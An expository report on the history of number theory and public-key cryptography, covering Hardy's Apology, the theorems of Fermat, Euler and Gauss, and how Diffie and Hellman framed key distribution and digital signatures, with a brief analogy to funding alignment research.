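# From pure number theory to public-key cryptography: what the case shows about unforeseen usefulness

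## Hardy's claim that number theory was useless, and the question it raises

Number theory is the study of whole numbers, especially divisibility and primes. A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. For example, 2, 3, 5 and 317 are prime, but 666 is not, because it equals 2 × 3 × 3 × 37. Mathematicians have studied number theory since the ancient Greeks, for most of that time with no practical use in mind.

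In the 1970s number theory became the basis of a new kind of cryptography, called public-key cryptography, which lets parties with no prior shared secret communicate securely or sign messages. A cipher is a procedure for turning a readable message into an unreadable one and back again. A key is the information, usually a long number, that determines how the procedure runs. An eavesdropper who knows the cipher but not the key cannot read the message. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a number-theoretic way of agreeing on a key over an open line, and in 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman followed with the encryption method RSA, named after their initials.

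People who defend research without an evident application often cite this history, and they tend to begin with G. H. Hardy (1877–1947), the Cambridge number theorist who wrote in 1940 that his subject had no practical or military use. Hardy did not boast that number theory was useless, though people usually tell the story that way, and cryptographers disproved less of his claim than the story suggests.

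### What Hardy wrote

Hardy (1940) wrote *A Mathematician's Apology* to justify a life spent on mathematics, using "apology" in its old sense of a defence. He was sixty-three, believed his creative years were over, and was writing in the first year of the Second World War. He based the book's passage about war on a short article he had written a few months earlier for a Cambridge student journal.

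Hardy's argument depends on what he meant by "useful". He wrote that a science is useful if its development increases people's material well-being and comfort, even indirectly. He did not count the pleasure that mathematics gives to those who can follow it, which he classed with the pleasures of poetry and music. Later in the book he added a time limit, defining useful knowledge as knowledge likely to contribute to material comfort "now or in the comparatively near future".

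Hardy then divided mathematics into "real" mathematics, which he called "almost wholly 'useless'", and "trivial" mathematics, which he considered useful and rather dull. Real mathematics is the work of Fermat, Euler, Gauss, Abel and Riemann. It has permanent aesthetic value, and he thought only its merit as art could justify it. Trivial mathematics is school arithmetic, algebra and calculus, together with the university technique that a good engineer needs. This division differs from the one between pure and applied mathematics. Hardy counted Maxwell, Einstein and Dirac among the real mathematicians, and he thought pure mathematics on the whole more useful than applied, since students learn their technique mainly from it.

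Part of Hardy's reasoning was that engineers work with small numbers, so he saw no practical importance in Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes. He considered ten significant figures generous, and thought the fifty million or so primes below a billion were enough for any engineer. RSA uses primes hundreds of digits long, so this argument no longer holds.

In the passage that people quote, Hardy wrote that "real mathematics has no effects on war." Nobody had yet found a warlike purpose for number theory or relativity, and it seemed to him "very unlikely that anyone will do so for many years". Ballistics and aerodynamics did serve war, but he found them too ugly and dull to count as real mathematics. He concluded that a real mathematician could have a clear conscience. Skovsmose, in *Hardy's deep sigh*, calls this the thesis of innocence.

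Hardy ended by writing that he had "never done anything 'useful'." He thought that none of his discoveries had made the world more or less pleasant to live in, or was likely to, and that by practical standards the value of his mathematical life was nil. He claimed only to have added something to knowledge and helped others add more.

### The popular version, and Cain's defence

A writer for the online mathematics magazine Plus describes the *Apology* as expressing pride in the "un-applicability of pure maths", and adds that cryptography proved Hardy very wrong about number theory. This is a mild example. The mathematician Alan Cain collected twenty statements of this kind for the commentary in Hardy and Cain (2019), *An Annotated Mathematician’s Apology*. Some of the writers he quotes, including distinguished mathematicians, say that Hardy exulted in uselessness or boasted of it. Others say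 that he fervently hoped nobody would ever apply his theorems, or that he believed mathematics must be useless to be beautiful.

Hardy wrote that it was a "misconception" to suppose that pure mathematicians glory in the uselessness of their work. If number theory could relieve suffering or serve some other honourable purpose, he said, no mathematician would be so foolish as to regret it. He took comfort in its harmlessness. Because science works for evil as well as for good, he thought number theorists could be glad that their subject's remoteness from ordinary life should keep it "gentle and clean". He did not assume that number theory would stay useless. "Time may change all this," he wrote, and he recalled that no one had foreseen what physicists would do with matrices and groups.

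The legend comes partly from Hardy's own words. In a 1915 lecture he said that people call a science useful if it tends to widen inequalities of wealth or promote the destruction of human life. By 1940 he was describing the remark as a rhetorical flourish, excusable in wartime. But the attitude writers attribute to him fits some older mathematicians better. Cain quotes E. W. Hobson, who said in 1912 that number theory had "never been soiled by any practical application" and wondered whether it would always remain undefiled.

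Cain's main point is that Hardy thought beautiful mathematics happened to be useless and useful mathematics happened to be dull, but never claimed that either had to be so. A later application therefore does not undermine Hardy's account of what makes mathematics valuable. On Cain's reading, Hardy was wrong only about how likely military applications were and how soon they would come.

Cain is right about pride and about the logic, but he goes too far when he writes that Hardy did not celebrate the lack of military uses. Hardy used the word "rejoicing" for what number theorists may feel about their subject's remoteness. In the student article, he said that a military use was unlikely for many years and added, "And of that I am glad". Being glad that a subject is harmless is different from being proud that it is useless, but there is some celebration in these lines.

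A more serious objection comes from comparing the article with the book. In the January 1940 article, Hardy wrote that real mathematics has no *direct* utility in war. He admitted that mathematicians were indirectly responsible for the mathematics of the workshops, because gunnery experts and aeroplane designers need mathematical training and the best training is in real mathematics. In the book he dropped this qualification and wrote that real mathematics "has no effects". Yet he kept the premise that people learn technique through pure mathematics, and a definition of usefulness that counts indirect benefits. So on his own terms, even without considering cryptography, real mathematics was already somewhat useful in 1940 and somewhat implicated in the war.

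Other critics offered counterexamples, some stronger than others. In 1970 Louis Mordell, who succeeded Hardy in his chair at Cambridge, pointed to the use of conic sections in describing planetary orbits and of Riemann's geometry in relativity. But Hardy had already granted that real mathematics helps physicists and astronomers, and denied only that this did much for anyone's comfort. The physicist Balthasar van der Pol, writing after Hardy's death, listed actual and potential uses of number theory itself.

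The best of these replies, in Cain's account of them, is Norman Levinson's 1970 article on error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that the receiver can repair transmission errors. Levinson showed that such codes depend on finite fields (number systems with finitely many elements) and use the law of quadratic reciprocity, which Hardy had named among the most beautiful theorems in number theory. Levinson misdescribed Hardy's attitude, as many others did, but he was right about the mathematics. He published six years before Diffie and Hellman, so cryptography was not the first practical field to use the kind of theorem that Hardy admired.

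Hardy's verdict on his own work needs a correction too. In 1908 he wrote a short letter to the journal *Science* about the proportions in which inherited traits occur in a population. The result, known to geneticists as the Hardy–Weinberg law, became his most widely known work. He thought the mathematics trivial, and Cain doubts that he knew how famous the law became.

### Which part of the claim cryptography refuted

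Hardy's sentence about war makes two claims. The first, that nobody had yet found a warlike purpose for number theory, was about 1940, so nothing that happened in 1976 could make it false. The second was a forecast that nobody was likely to find one for many years. Diffie and Hellman published thirty-six years later, which is "many years" in ordinary English. So the forecast held for number theory, and Cain concedes more than he needs to when he allows that Hardy misjudged the time-scale.

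The concession is fair for relativity. Hardy put relativity in the same sentence as number theory, and in the January article he had included quantum mechanics as well. His forecast failed quickly in physics. The first atomic bombs fell five years later, and Cain names both theories as examples of the kind of physics that led to them. A second article in Plus gives satellite navigation as a peaceful use of relativity and the internet as one of quantum mechanics.

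Cryptography did refute the generalisation behind the forecast. Hardy had concluded from the evidence so far that "it is what is commonplace and dull that counts for practical life", but a theorem's beauty turned out not to predict whether anyone would find a use for it. RSA, which has been used in commerce and government across the world, rests on theorems of Fermat and Euler, the first two names on his list of real mathematicians.

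Because of cryptography, number theorists also can no longer assume that a result will stay out of war because it seems remote from it. The same encryption can protect a hospital's records or an army's orders. This would have pained Hardy, though how much is hard to say. The number theorist Atle Selberg told interviewers that the cryptographic uses of his subject would have caused Hardy great grief. Coutinho, in *Coda*, is more careful, noting that Hardy remained a confirmed pacifist but that "we can only guess" his reaction. From what he wrote, he would have welcomed the honourable uses and hated the military ones.

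Hardy also held that nobody can justify the life of a real mathematician by the usefulness of the work, a claim that is harder to assess. His test counts only usefulness in the comparatively near future, so RSA, which came three centuries after Fermat died in 1665, does not justify Fermat's life by that test. Whether the test should exclude so late a benefit is open to argument. Someone who cares about the whole future will count the benefit in full, but a patron deciding in the 1640s whether to support Fermat could not have known of it and would have had other uses for the money. Hardy's time limit is therefore close to the central issue for anyone who pays for research, though it looks like a technicality in the *Apology*.

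### Two reasons for doing research

Hardy never argued that society should support pure mathematics because some of it will turn out to be useful, though people now draw that lesson from his case. Other writers had already made that argument, and Cain traces several of them. Bertrand Russell observed in 1907 that the Greeks studied conic sections with no idea that Kepler would need them some eighteen centuries later, and concluded that nobody can tell in advance which mathematics will prove useful. The educator Abraham Flexner made the same case for curiosity in general in his 1939 essay "The usefulness of useless knowledge". The mathematician E. T. Bell went further and advised against steering mathematicians towards immediate applications, since he thought the attempt usually produces shoddy work.

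Lancelot Hogben, who wrote a popular book on mathematics that Hardy disliked, held nearly the opposite view. He thought mathematics advances when there is real work for mathematicians to do, and stagnates when it becomes the plaything of an isolated class. Public-key cryptography gives some support to Bell's view, because the theorems were old, and some to Hogben's, because the cryptographers had a problem and went looking for mathematics that would solve it.

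In this report, *curiosity-driven research* means research that people choose for its intellectual interest, with no outside use in mind. *Mission-driven research* means research that people choose because it may solve a stated practical problem, whoever pays for it.

The labels "pure" and "applied" describe why a mathematician chose a problem, not its subject matter. Richard Courant argued at a symposium in 1961 that pure and applied mathematics differ in the mathematician's aim, not in content. Paul Halmos wrote in 1981 that the applied mathematician wants to understand the world and perhaps to change it, while the pure mathematician is often just curious. One person can do both kinds of work. J. E. Littlewood, Hardy's closest collaborator, spent part of the First World War computing range tables for artillery.

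The motive in question is also narrower than a researcher's private feelings, since it is only the reason for choosing a problem. Hardy thought that curiosity, professional pride and ambition drive physiologists as much as mathematicians, and he said he would not believe a physiologist who claimed to work mainly for the good of humanity. Even if he was right, a physiologist who enjoys the puzzle and wants the fame may still have picked that puzzle because people were dying of a disease, which makes the research mission-driven.

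Who pays for research also doesn't show whether curiosity or a mission drives it. Universities employed Hardy to think about primes, but a university also employed Hellman, who was working with Diffie on a stated problem in communications. A government agency or a company can likewise hire a mathematician and let her follow her interests. If we took university funding as the mark of curiosity, we would credit the public breakthroughs of 1976 and 1977 to curiosity without asking why their inventors took up the problem.

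The distinction is useful today in the debate over *alignment research*, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. The field has a mission, but parts of it are abstract theory only distantly connected to any actual system. People often judge such work by asking for its *theory of impact*, an explicit account of how the research should lead to a desired outcome. Diffie and Hellman could have given theirs in a sentence, but Hardy could have given none for the theory of primes, and he said so in print. A funder who required one would have rejected Hardy and backed the cryptographers, who then needed theorems that mathematicians like Hardy had proved.

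How much of the benefit of public-key cryptography came from curiosity-driven number theory, and how much from mission-driven cryptography? And what does the answer imply for how funders should pay for alignment research?

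## The number theory that was ready before 1976

Diffie–Hellman and RSA use only a small part of number theory. Students learn almost all of that part in a first course, and mathematicians had published almost all of it by 1801. The exception is the prime number theorem, which describes how common primes are and was not proved until 1896. How much credit curiosity deserves for this material depends on why people first developed it, and their reasons were more mixed than in the popular story.

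### Arithmetic with remainders

Modular arithmetic is arithmetic with remainders after division by a fixed number, called the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14, and 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12. Mathematicians write 14 ≡ 2 (mod 12) and say that 14 is congruent to 2 modulo 12, which means that 12 divides the difference between them. Carl Friedrich Gauss introduced this notation in his *Disquisitiones Arithmeticae* in 1801.

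Replacing a number in a sum or product by its remainder, at any stage, leaves the final remainder unchanged and keeps the numbers small. IBM's *Random Number Generation and Testing* (1959), a manual for computer users, shows this way that 31 divides 1 + 147 × 2^147, a number of 47 digits. Dividing 2^5 = 32 by 31 leaves 1, so 2^145, which is (2^5)^29, also leaves 1, and 2^147 leaves 4. Since 147 ≡ −8 (mod 31), the whole expression is congruent to 1 + (−8)(4) = −31, which is congruent to 0, so 31 divides it.

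Remainders of large powers are also quick to compute. To find the remainder of a^37, one squares a repeatedly to get a^2, a^4, a^8, a^16 and a^32, taking the remainder each time, and then multiplies a^32 × a^4 × a. Diffie (1988), in *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography*, puts the number of multiplications at about 2,000 for a modulus of 1,000 binary digits, even when the exponent is as long as the modulus.

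Division by a number works only if the number shares no factor with the modulus except 1. It then has a modular inverse, a number whose product with it leaves remainder 1. Modulo 6, for example, 2 × 1 and 2 × 4 leave the same remainder, but 1 and 4 do not, so the 2 can't be cancelled.

Euclid's algorithm finds inverses. Euclid defined prime and composite numbers in Book VII of his *Elements*, which Elkenbracht-Huizing, in *Historical Background of the Number Field Sieve Factoring Method*, dates to about 300 BC. In the same book, he finds the largest number that divides two others by repeatedly dividing the larger by the smaller and replacing the larger with the remainder. Starting from 31 and 7, the remainders are 3 and then 1, so 31 and 7 share no factor greater than 1. Working backwards gives the inverse. Since 3 = 31 − 4 × 7 and 1 = 7 − 2 × 3, it follows that 1 = 9 × 7 − 2 × 31. So 9 ×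 7 ≡ 1 (mod 31), and 9 is the inverse of 7. The method is fast even for numbers hundreds of digits long. Euclid gave no motive for it, but by the seventh century Indian astronomers were using a version to solve problems about planetary cycles.

The Chinese remainder theorem has a similar history. The *Sunzi Suanjing*, a Chinese arithmetic manual from roughly the third to fifth century, includes the problem of finding a number that leaves remainders of 2, 3 and 2 when divided by 3, 5 and 7. The smallest answer is 23, and the others differ from it by multiples of 3 × 5 × 7 = 105. If no two moduli share a factor greater than 1, the remainders determine the number up to multiples of the moduli's product. Sunzi's problem looks like a puzzle, but Qin Jiushao, who published a general method in 1247, also applied it to the calendar. In RSA, the theorem lets the holder of the secret key calculate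 modulo two primes separately, which is faster than working modulo their product.

### The theorems of Fermat and Euler

Pierre de Fermat was a magistrate in Toulouse who did mathematics in his spare time. In a letter of October 1640 he stated what mathematicians now call his little theorem: if p is prime and does not divide a, then a^(p−1) ≡ 1 (mod p). For example, if p = 7 and a = 2, then 2^6 = 64, which is 9 × 7 + 1. He left out the proof, saying he was afraid it would be too long.

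Fermat had been working on perfect numbers, which equal the sum of their smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. Euclid had shown how to make a perfect number from any prime of the form 2^k − 1, so Fermat wanted to know which numbers of that form are prime. His theorem rules out most possible prime factors, because it implies that when k is an odd prime, every prime factor of 2^k − 1 is one more than a multiple of 2k. For k = 37, the first such primes are 149 and 223, and 223 divides 2^37 − 1. So Fermat's theorem began as a shortcut for factoring, although nobody needed those factors for anything outside mathematics.

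Leonhard Euler published the first proof about a century later. His friend Christian Goldbach had drawn his attention to Fermat's unproved claims in 1729, and Euler worked on them for decades. In 1763 he published a version for any modulus n. It uses the totient function φ(n), which counts the numbers from 1 to n that share no factor with n other than 1. Euler's theorem states that if a is any whole number that shares no such factor with n, then a^φ(n) ≡ 1 (mod n). For n = 10, those numbers are 1, 3, 7 and 9, so φ(10) = 4. Their fourth powers, 1, 81, 2,401 and 6,561, all end in 1, as the theorem requires.

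RSA relies on two facts about φ(n). First, if n is the product of two different primes p and q, then φ(n) = (p − 1)(q − 1), which is easy to compute from p and q, but nobody knows a fast way to find φ(n) from a large n alone. Second, since a^φ(n) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n, the remainders of the powers of a repeat every φ(n) steps. For example, φ(10) = 4, so 3^5 = 243 ends in 3, just as 3^1 does. RSA decryption uses this repetition to recover the original message.

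### Primitive roots and Gauss's indices

IBM's manual lists the powers of two numbers modulo 31. The powers of 5 cycle through 5, 25 and 1. The powers of 3 begin 3, 9, 27, 19, 26, 16, 17, 20 and pass through all thirty remainders from 1 to 30 before they repeat, so mathematicians call 3 a primitive root of 31. Euler tried to prove that every prime has a primitive root, but his proof had a gap, and Gauss gave a complete one in 1801.

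Once a primitive root is fixed, every remainder except 0 has an exponent, which Gauss called its index and which is now called its discrete logarithm. Modulo 31, with 3 as the primitive root, the index of 5 is 20, because 3^20 ≡ 5. Gauss valued indices because, like ordinary logarithms, they turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 31, the indices of 4 and 7 are 18 and 28. Their sum is 46, and subtracting 30 leaves 16, which is the index of 28, the product of 4 and 7. Gauss printed tables of indices for primes and prime powers below 100. He also used primitive roots to work out which regular polygons can be constructed with a ruler and compass, a question that went back to the Greeks.

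Ordinary logarithms are easy to approximate because larger numbers have larger logarithms, but discrete logarithms have no such order. Modulo 31, the discrete logarithms of 26, 27, 28 and 29 to base 3 are 5, 3, 16 and 9, so knowing one gives no hint about its neighbours. Gauss's readers could look up discrete logarithms in his tables, whereas Diffie–Hellman depends on a modulus so large that nobody can make the table.

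According to IBM's manual, there is no easy way to produce a primitive root for a large modulus, though anyone can test a candidate. For a prime p, the candidate is a primitive root if raising it to the power (p − 1)/r and dividing by p never leaves a remainder of 1, for any prime factor r of p − 1. For 31, the powers to check are the 15th, 10th and 6th. The candidate 3 leaves remainders of 30, 25 and 16, so it is a primitive root. The test requires the prime factors of p − 1, which can be hard to find.

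### How common large primes are

RSA needs large secret primes, and Diffie–Hellman needs a large prime modulus. Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes, but his proof does not show how long it will take to find a large one. Gauss, at about fifteen, studied tables of primes and noticed that near a large number x, roughly one number in ln x is prime, where ln x (the natural logarithm) is the exponent to which e, about 2.718, must be raised to give x. Adrien-Marie Legendre published a similar formula in 1798.

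The prime number theorem makes the pattern precise. The number of primes up to x, divided by x/ln x, approaches 1 as x grows. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and x/ln x is about 72,382, so the ratio is about 1.08. At a billion, the ratio is about 1.05. Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin proved the theorem independently in 1896.

Suppose someone wants a prime near 2^1024, a number of 309 decimal digits. The natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.6931, so ln(2^1024) is 1,024 × 0.6931, or about 710, and about one number in 710 near there is prime. Even numbers this large are not prime, so someone who picks only odd numbers at random should expect to try about 355 of them to find a prime. The chance of finding none in 3,550 tries is about 1 in 22,000. Roughly 10^305 primes have exactly 1,024 binary digits, so two people who choose at random will not pick the same one.

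The searcher must also recognise a prime, and Fermat's little theorem helps. If n is an odd prime, then 2^(n−1) leaves a remainder of 1 on division by n. For n = 15 the remainder of 2^14 is 4, so we know that 15 is not prime without having to find a factor. The test is fast but not perfect, because 341 = 11 × 31 passes it. Mathematicians devised better tests around the time of RSA.

### Whether anyone used Hardy's own research

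Of the results above, only the prime number theorem belongs to Hardy's field, analytic number theory, which studies whole numbers with the methods of calculus. The rest is elementary, meaning that it needs no calculus. Hardy knew it thoroughly and taught it, and most of it is in the textbook he published with E. M. Wright in 1938. But his research was on other questions. In 1914 he proved that infinitely many zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which governs the finer distribution of the primes, lie on the line where Riemann conjectured they all lie. With Ramanujan he found a formula for the number of ways to write a whole number as a sum, and with Littlewood he developed methods for problems such as Goldbach's conjecture. Neither Diffie–Hellman nor RSA uses any of this research.

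Even the prime number theorem matters less than it seems to. In the early 1850s Pafnuty Chebyshev had already proved that for large x the number of primes stays within about 11 per cent of x/ln x, which is accurate enough for planning a search. A programmer who had never heard of either result could soon find a prime by testing numbers. Levinson (1970), in *Coding Theory*, observed that in some areas of applied mathematics pure mathematics offers at best reassurance, while the procedures come from elsewhere. Here the prime number theorem offers the reassurance, and the procedures come from Euclid, Fermat, Euler and Gauss.

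One piece of Hardy's work does come close to practical use. Users of Diffie–Hellman often choose a "safe" prime, a prime p of the form 2q + 1 where q is also prime. The only prime factors of p − 1 are then 2 and q, so testing for a primitive root is easy, and one known shortcut for finding discrete logarithms fails. A conjecture that Hardy and Littlewood published in 1923 implies that about one in 380,000 numbers q near 2^1023 gives a safe prime. Nobody has proved the conjecture, or even that there are infinitely many safe primes. The conjecture predicts how long a search for a safe prime will take, but the search would work just as well without it.

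Cryptographers found a use for number theory, the subject Hardy loved, but hardly any for what he discovered in it. People who say that cryptography refuted Hardy about "his" mathematics are therefore confusing the subject with his own contributions to it.

### Uses of number theory before 1976

Number theory had practical uses besides error-correcting codes before public-key cryptography. People had been using it on computers since the 1940s.

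Many problems are easier to solve by random sampling than by exact calculation. To estimate the volume of an awkward shape, for example, you can enclose it in a cube, scatter points at random through the cube and count the fraction that fall inside the shape. This is the Monte Carlo method, and it needs a large supply of random numbers. In 1949 the number theorist D. H. Lehmer described a way to produce numbers that look random. Taussky and Todd, in *Generation and Testing of Pseudo-random Numbers*, a 1954 report for the US National Bureau of Standards, give the version for ENIAC, the electronic computer that the US Army had commissioned for its artillery tables. This version multiplies the previous number by 23 and takes the remainder after dividing by 10^8 + 1.

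A sequence like this must eventually repeat. In IBM's manual, Gauss's theory of primitive roots is used to calculate how soon. The modulus 100,000,001 is 17 × 5,882,353, and 23 is a primitive root of the larger factor, so the powers of 23 modulo that prime repeat only after 5,882,352 steps. Modulo 17 they repeat after a number of steps that divides 16, and 16 divides 5,882,352, so the whole sequence has 5,882,352 terms. Taussky and Todd add that no larger multiplier gives a longer period with this modulus, and no smaller one gives a period more than half as long.

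From 1950 the Bureau used a generator of the same kind for experiments in solving differential equations and inverting matrices. By the end of the decade, businesses were using the method too. IBM's manual describes a simulation of a factory workshop that used about 5,000 random numbers in a fifteen-minute run. It also describes simulations of road traffic for designing highways and signals. *The Linear Congruential Method* (1980), a draft section of Donald Knuth's textbook on algorithms, describes special cases of Lehmer's scheme as by far the most popular generators then in use.

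This counts against Hardy's forecast that nobody was likely to find a warlike purpose for number theory "for many years". Taussky and Todd cite M. L. Juncosa, who was testing such generators in 1954 at the army's Ballistic Research Laboratory in Maryland. If that counts as a warlike purpose, the forecast held for fourteen years at most, rather than the thirty-six between the *Apology* and Diffie and Hellman. Hardy could fairly have replied that number theory only kept the sequence from repeating too soon, and that the simulations were the dull mathematics he had always associated with war, but this reply concedes an indirect use.

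Error-correcting codes used deeper mathematics. Levinson starts with a code devised by Richard Hamming. It sends eleven binary digits of message with four check digits, and if one of the fifteen arrives wrong, the receiver can calculate which one. A code that corrects up to three errors uses a finite field of sixteen elements, in which the powers of a single element α run through all fifteen nonzero elements, just as the powers of 3 run through all the nonzero residues modulo 31. Three blocks of check equations, built from the powers of α, α^3 and α^5, are enough to locate the errors. Levinson constructs the field from a factor of one of Gauss's cyclotomic polynomials. He also mentions the Chinese remainder theorem as a tool used in coding theory.

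Most of the people who brought finite fields into coding were trained as mathematicians. But an engineer, W. W. Peterson, found an efficient way to decode, which Levinson considers the most important thing for actual use.

The same algebra describes a simple electronic circuit, the linear feedback shift register, which produces each new binary digit by adding certain earlier digits modulo 2. If each new digit is the sum of the previous digit and the one four places back, a register starting from 0001 outputs 000111101011001 and then repeats. These fifteen digits are the top row of the matrix from which Levinson builds his three-error code. Engineers were using longer registers of this kind in the 1950s and 1960s, for example in radar and jam-resistant radio links.

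The breaking of Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War, does not belong on this list, though people sometimes include it. The Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski reconstructed the machine's wiring in 1932 using a theorem about permutations (rearrangements, here of the alphabet) and key settings that French intelligence had bought from a German informant. At Bletchley Park, Alan Turing and Gordon Welchman designed a machine that eliminated settings inconsistent with a guess at part of a message. None of this work depended on primes or divisibility. Turing did publish research on the zeta function, which may be one source of the confusion.

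Enigma does count against Hardy's broader claim, though. Permutations belong to group theory, a branch of pure mathematics, and British codebreakers began reading wartime Enigma messages in January 1940, the same month his article on mathematics and war appeared in a student journal. Hardy could not have known about their work. He might have called Rejewski's theorem too simple to be real mathematics, but it had a considerable effect on the war.

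### Jevons's number

Some writers trace the idea behind RSA to *The principles of science*, an 1874 book on scientific method by the English economist and logician William Stanley Jevons. Jevons was explaining why it is harder to infer a law from its results than to work out the results of a known law, and he compared this with a labyrinth, which is harder to leave than to enter. He also used multiplication as an example, challenging the reader to find the two numbers whose product is 8,616,460,799. He added, "I think it unlikely that anyone but myself will ever know."

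Others did find the factors, which are 89,681 and 96,079. MathWorld, an online encyclopedia, lists published factorisations by D. N. Lehmer (father of the Lehmer who devised the random-number generator) in 1903 and Solomon Golomb in 1996.

Jevons based his prediction on the belief that the only way to recover the factors was to try one prime after another. He estimated that this would take a good computer, meaning a person who calculates for a living, many weeks. The estimate is reasonable for that method, since there are about 8,700 primes to try. But Fermat had known a better method more than two centuries earlier, which is to find a square that exceeds the number by another square. The first whole number whose square is large enough is 92,825, and the 56th one tried, 92,880, works: 92,880² − 3,199² = 8,616,460,799. The factors are therefore 92,880 − 3,199 = 89,681 and 92,880 + 3,199 =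 96,079. Knuth, as quoted in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), says Fermat could have done this on the back of an envelope in under ten minutes. The method is quick here only because Jevons happened to choose two factors close together.

Jevons also wrote that the only way to tell whether a number is prime is to search through possible divisors, a claim that was becoming outdated as he wrote. According to a mailing-list post, *History of Factoring*, mathematicians of the time were turning Fermat's little theorem into tests for primes. One of them, Édouard Lucas, announced in 1876 that 2^127 − 1, a 39-digit number, is prime.

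Jevons had part of the idea behind RSA, but he did not anticipate the system itself, although the lecture slides *An Early Idea on Factoring* claim he did. He saw that multiplying is easy and factoring is hard, which is a good example of what cryptographers now call a one-way function, a function that is easy to compute and believed to be infeasible to invert. In the same passage he remarked that writing in cipher is easier than deciphering without the key. But these are separate items in a list, with algebraic equations and integration between them, and he never suggested making a cipher out of factoring. He also had no notion of a trapdoor, which is secret information that makes a particular one-way function easy to invert. RSA needs one so that the intended recipient can read the message.

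### What was missing

Jevons also claimed that the inverse of every mathematical operation, including subtraction and division, is far harder than the direct process. This is wrong, and the mistake is a serious one for cryptography. Euclid's algorithm quickly reverses modular multiplication, even though the result looks scrambled. Modular exponentiation looks similar, but nobody knows a fast way to reverse it when the modulus is large and well chosen. To tell such cases apart, mathematicians needed a way to measure how the work grows as the numbers get longer. Computer scientists developed a general theory of this, computational complexity, only in the 1960s and early 1970s. Diffie recalls looking for suitable hard problems in a chapter of a textbook on the subject. The theory made it possible to ask precisely whether factoring and discrete logarithms are hard, but nobody has yet proved that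 they are.

Fast computers were missing too. A modern computer can easily do the two thousand multiplications of 1,000-bit numbers needed for a single modular power. By hand, each would take about 90,000 multiplications of single digits. At one a second, without stopping, the modular power would take nearly six years, not counting the additions and divisions. Hardy could have written down RSA in 1940, but nobody could have used it with numbers large enough to be safe.

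Number theorists such as Fermat and Gauss also saw difficulty as something to overcome, and had no reason to want a hard problem. In the *Disquisitiones* Gauss wrote that distinguishing primes from composite numbers and factoring the composites were among the most important problems in arithmetic. He complained that the existing methods were too laborious for large numbers and offered better ones. By the mid-1970s Diffie and Hellman were looking for functions that nobody could invert. Diffie recalls that their Stanford colleague John Gill suggested raising numbers to powers modulo a prime, because recovering the exponent was thought to be difficult.

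## The problem that cryptographers posed in the 1970s

Diffie and Hellman wanted a function that nobody could invert so that two strangers could agree on a secret key and people could sign electronic messages. Both were practical needs that came from the spread of computer networks.

### Too many keys

With the ciphers of the time, the sender and receiver used the same key, so they had to share it before they could communicate privately. They couldn't send it over the line they wanted to protect, because an eavesdropper could copy it. Armies sent keys by courier, and a business could use registered mail. The key distribution problem is how two parties can share a secret key without a secure channel.

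In a network where any two users may want to talk privately, each pair needs its own key. Multiplying n users by the n − 1 others counts every pair twice, so n users need n(n − 1)/2 keys. A hundred users need 4,950 keys, and a thousand need 499,500. Hellman (2002), in *An Overview of Public Key Cryptography*, a reprint of his 1978 article with a new introduction, puts the figure for a million subscribers at almost 500 billion. Diffie gives twenty million billion for a network the size of the North American telephone system.

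Armies could cope because the chain of command limits who talks to whom, but they still needed a great many keys. Van Oorschot repeats, in *Public Key Cryptography's Impact on Society*, Diffie's remark that the US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly once had the biggest printing press in the world, which it used partly to print keys. Businesses have no such chain of command. Diffie and Hellman (1976) pointed out in *New Directions in Cryptography* that business people often need a private conversation with someone they have never dealt with, and won't wait for a courier. Delivering the keys was the expensive part, since encryption itself was becoming cheap. In March 1975 the National Bureau of Standards proposed a cipher for general use, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), and by 1978 Hellman expected a chip for it to cost about ten dollars.

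One existing solution was a key distribution centre. Each user shares one permanent key with the centre, so n users need only n permanent keys. When two users want to talk, the centre sends both a fresh key. But the centre could then read their messages, and so could a burglar who broke into it or a court that ordered it to hand over its keys.

Diffie did not regard this as a solution, because he valued cryptography for letting people avoid trusting anyone else. In a 1992 interview with Furger (*Interview with Whitfield Diffie*, 2002), he recalled working near a large shared computer at MIT in the 1960s. A court that wanted a user's files could have ordered the system's programmers to produce them. In 1965 someone told him, wrongly, that the NSA encrypted telephone calls inside its own building, and he began to wonder how any two people in North America could make a spontaneous private call.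 He later called his attitude to distribution centres a "misunderstanding" because it kept him from rediscovering a method that works, though it also kept him looking for a better one.

### The signature problem

Diffie's second problem dates from 1969, when he went to work for John McCarthy at Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory. McCarthy had just written a paper about people buying and selling things through terminals in their homes. Diffie couldn't see what would replace the signed contract. A handwritten signature is evidence because it is hard to copy, whereas anyone can copy a digital message perfectly.

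A shared key can't serve as a signature. It lets Bob check that a message came from someone who has the key, but Bob has the key too, so he could have written the message himself, and a court could not tell who wrote it. Diffie and Hellman gave the example of a dishonest stockbroker who forges orders from clients to cover up unauthorised trading. A client might also deny having placed an order that lost money. A digital signature has to be one that anyone can check but only the signer can produce.

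### From radar and passwords to the trapdoor

Diffie traced his solution to two techniques from the 1950s and 1960s. The first came from the US Air Force, where a group under Horst Feistel began work in 1952 on telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones. If a friendly aircraft always gives the same reply to a radar signal, the enemy can record the reply and play it back. To prevent this, the radar in Feistel's system sends a new random challenge each time, and the aircraft encrypts it with a secret key and returns the result. But the radar needs the same key to check the answer, so an enemy who captures a radar can pass as a friend.

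The second technique protects computer passwords. If a computer stores its users' passwords in a table, anyone who steals the table can impersonate every user. Roger Needham of Cambridge University had the computer store f(password) instead, where f is a one-way function. At each login, the computer applies f to what the user types and compares the result with the stored value.

Diffie and Hellman made the idea of a one-way function precise by requiring that, for almost every output y, it be infeasible to find any x for which f(x) = y. Mathematicians, by contrast, usually say a function has no inverse when several inputs share an output. A function that turns every input into 7 has no inverse in this sense, but it would be useless for passwords because every password would work. For a login, Diffie and Hellman thought it reasonable for computing f to take a million instructions, which cost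 about ten cents in 1976, but they wanted inverting f to take at least 10^30 instructions.

Needham's method protects the password table, but an eavesdropper can still record a password on its way to the computer and use it later. Feistel's method prevents that attack but does not protect the secret key stored in the radar. Diffie realized that a system could provide both kinds of protection if the challenger could ask questions it could not answer itself and still check the answers.

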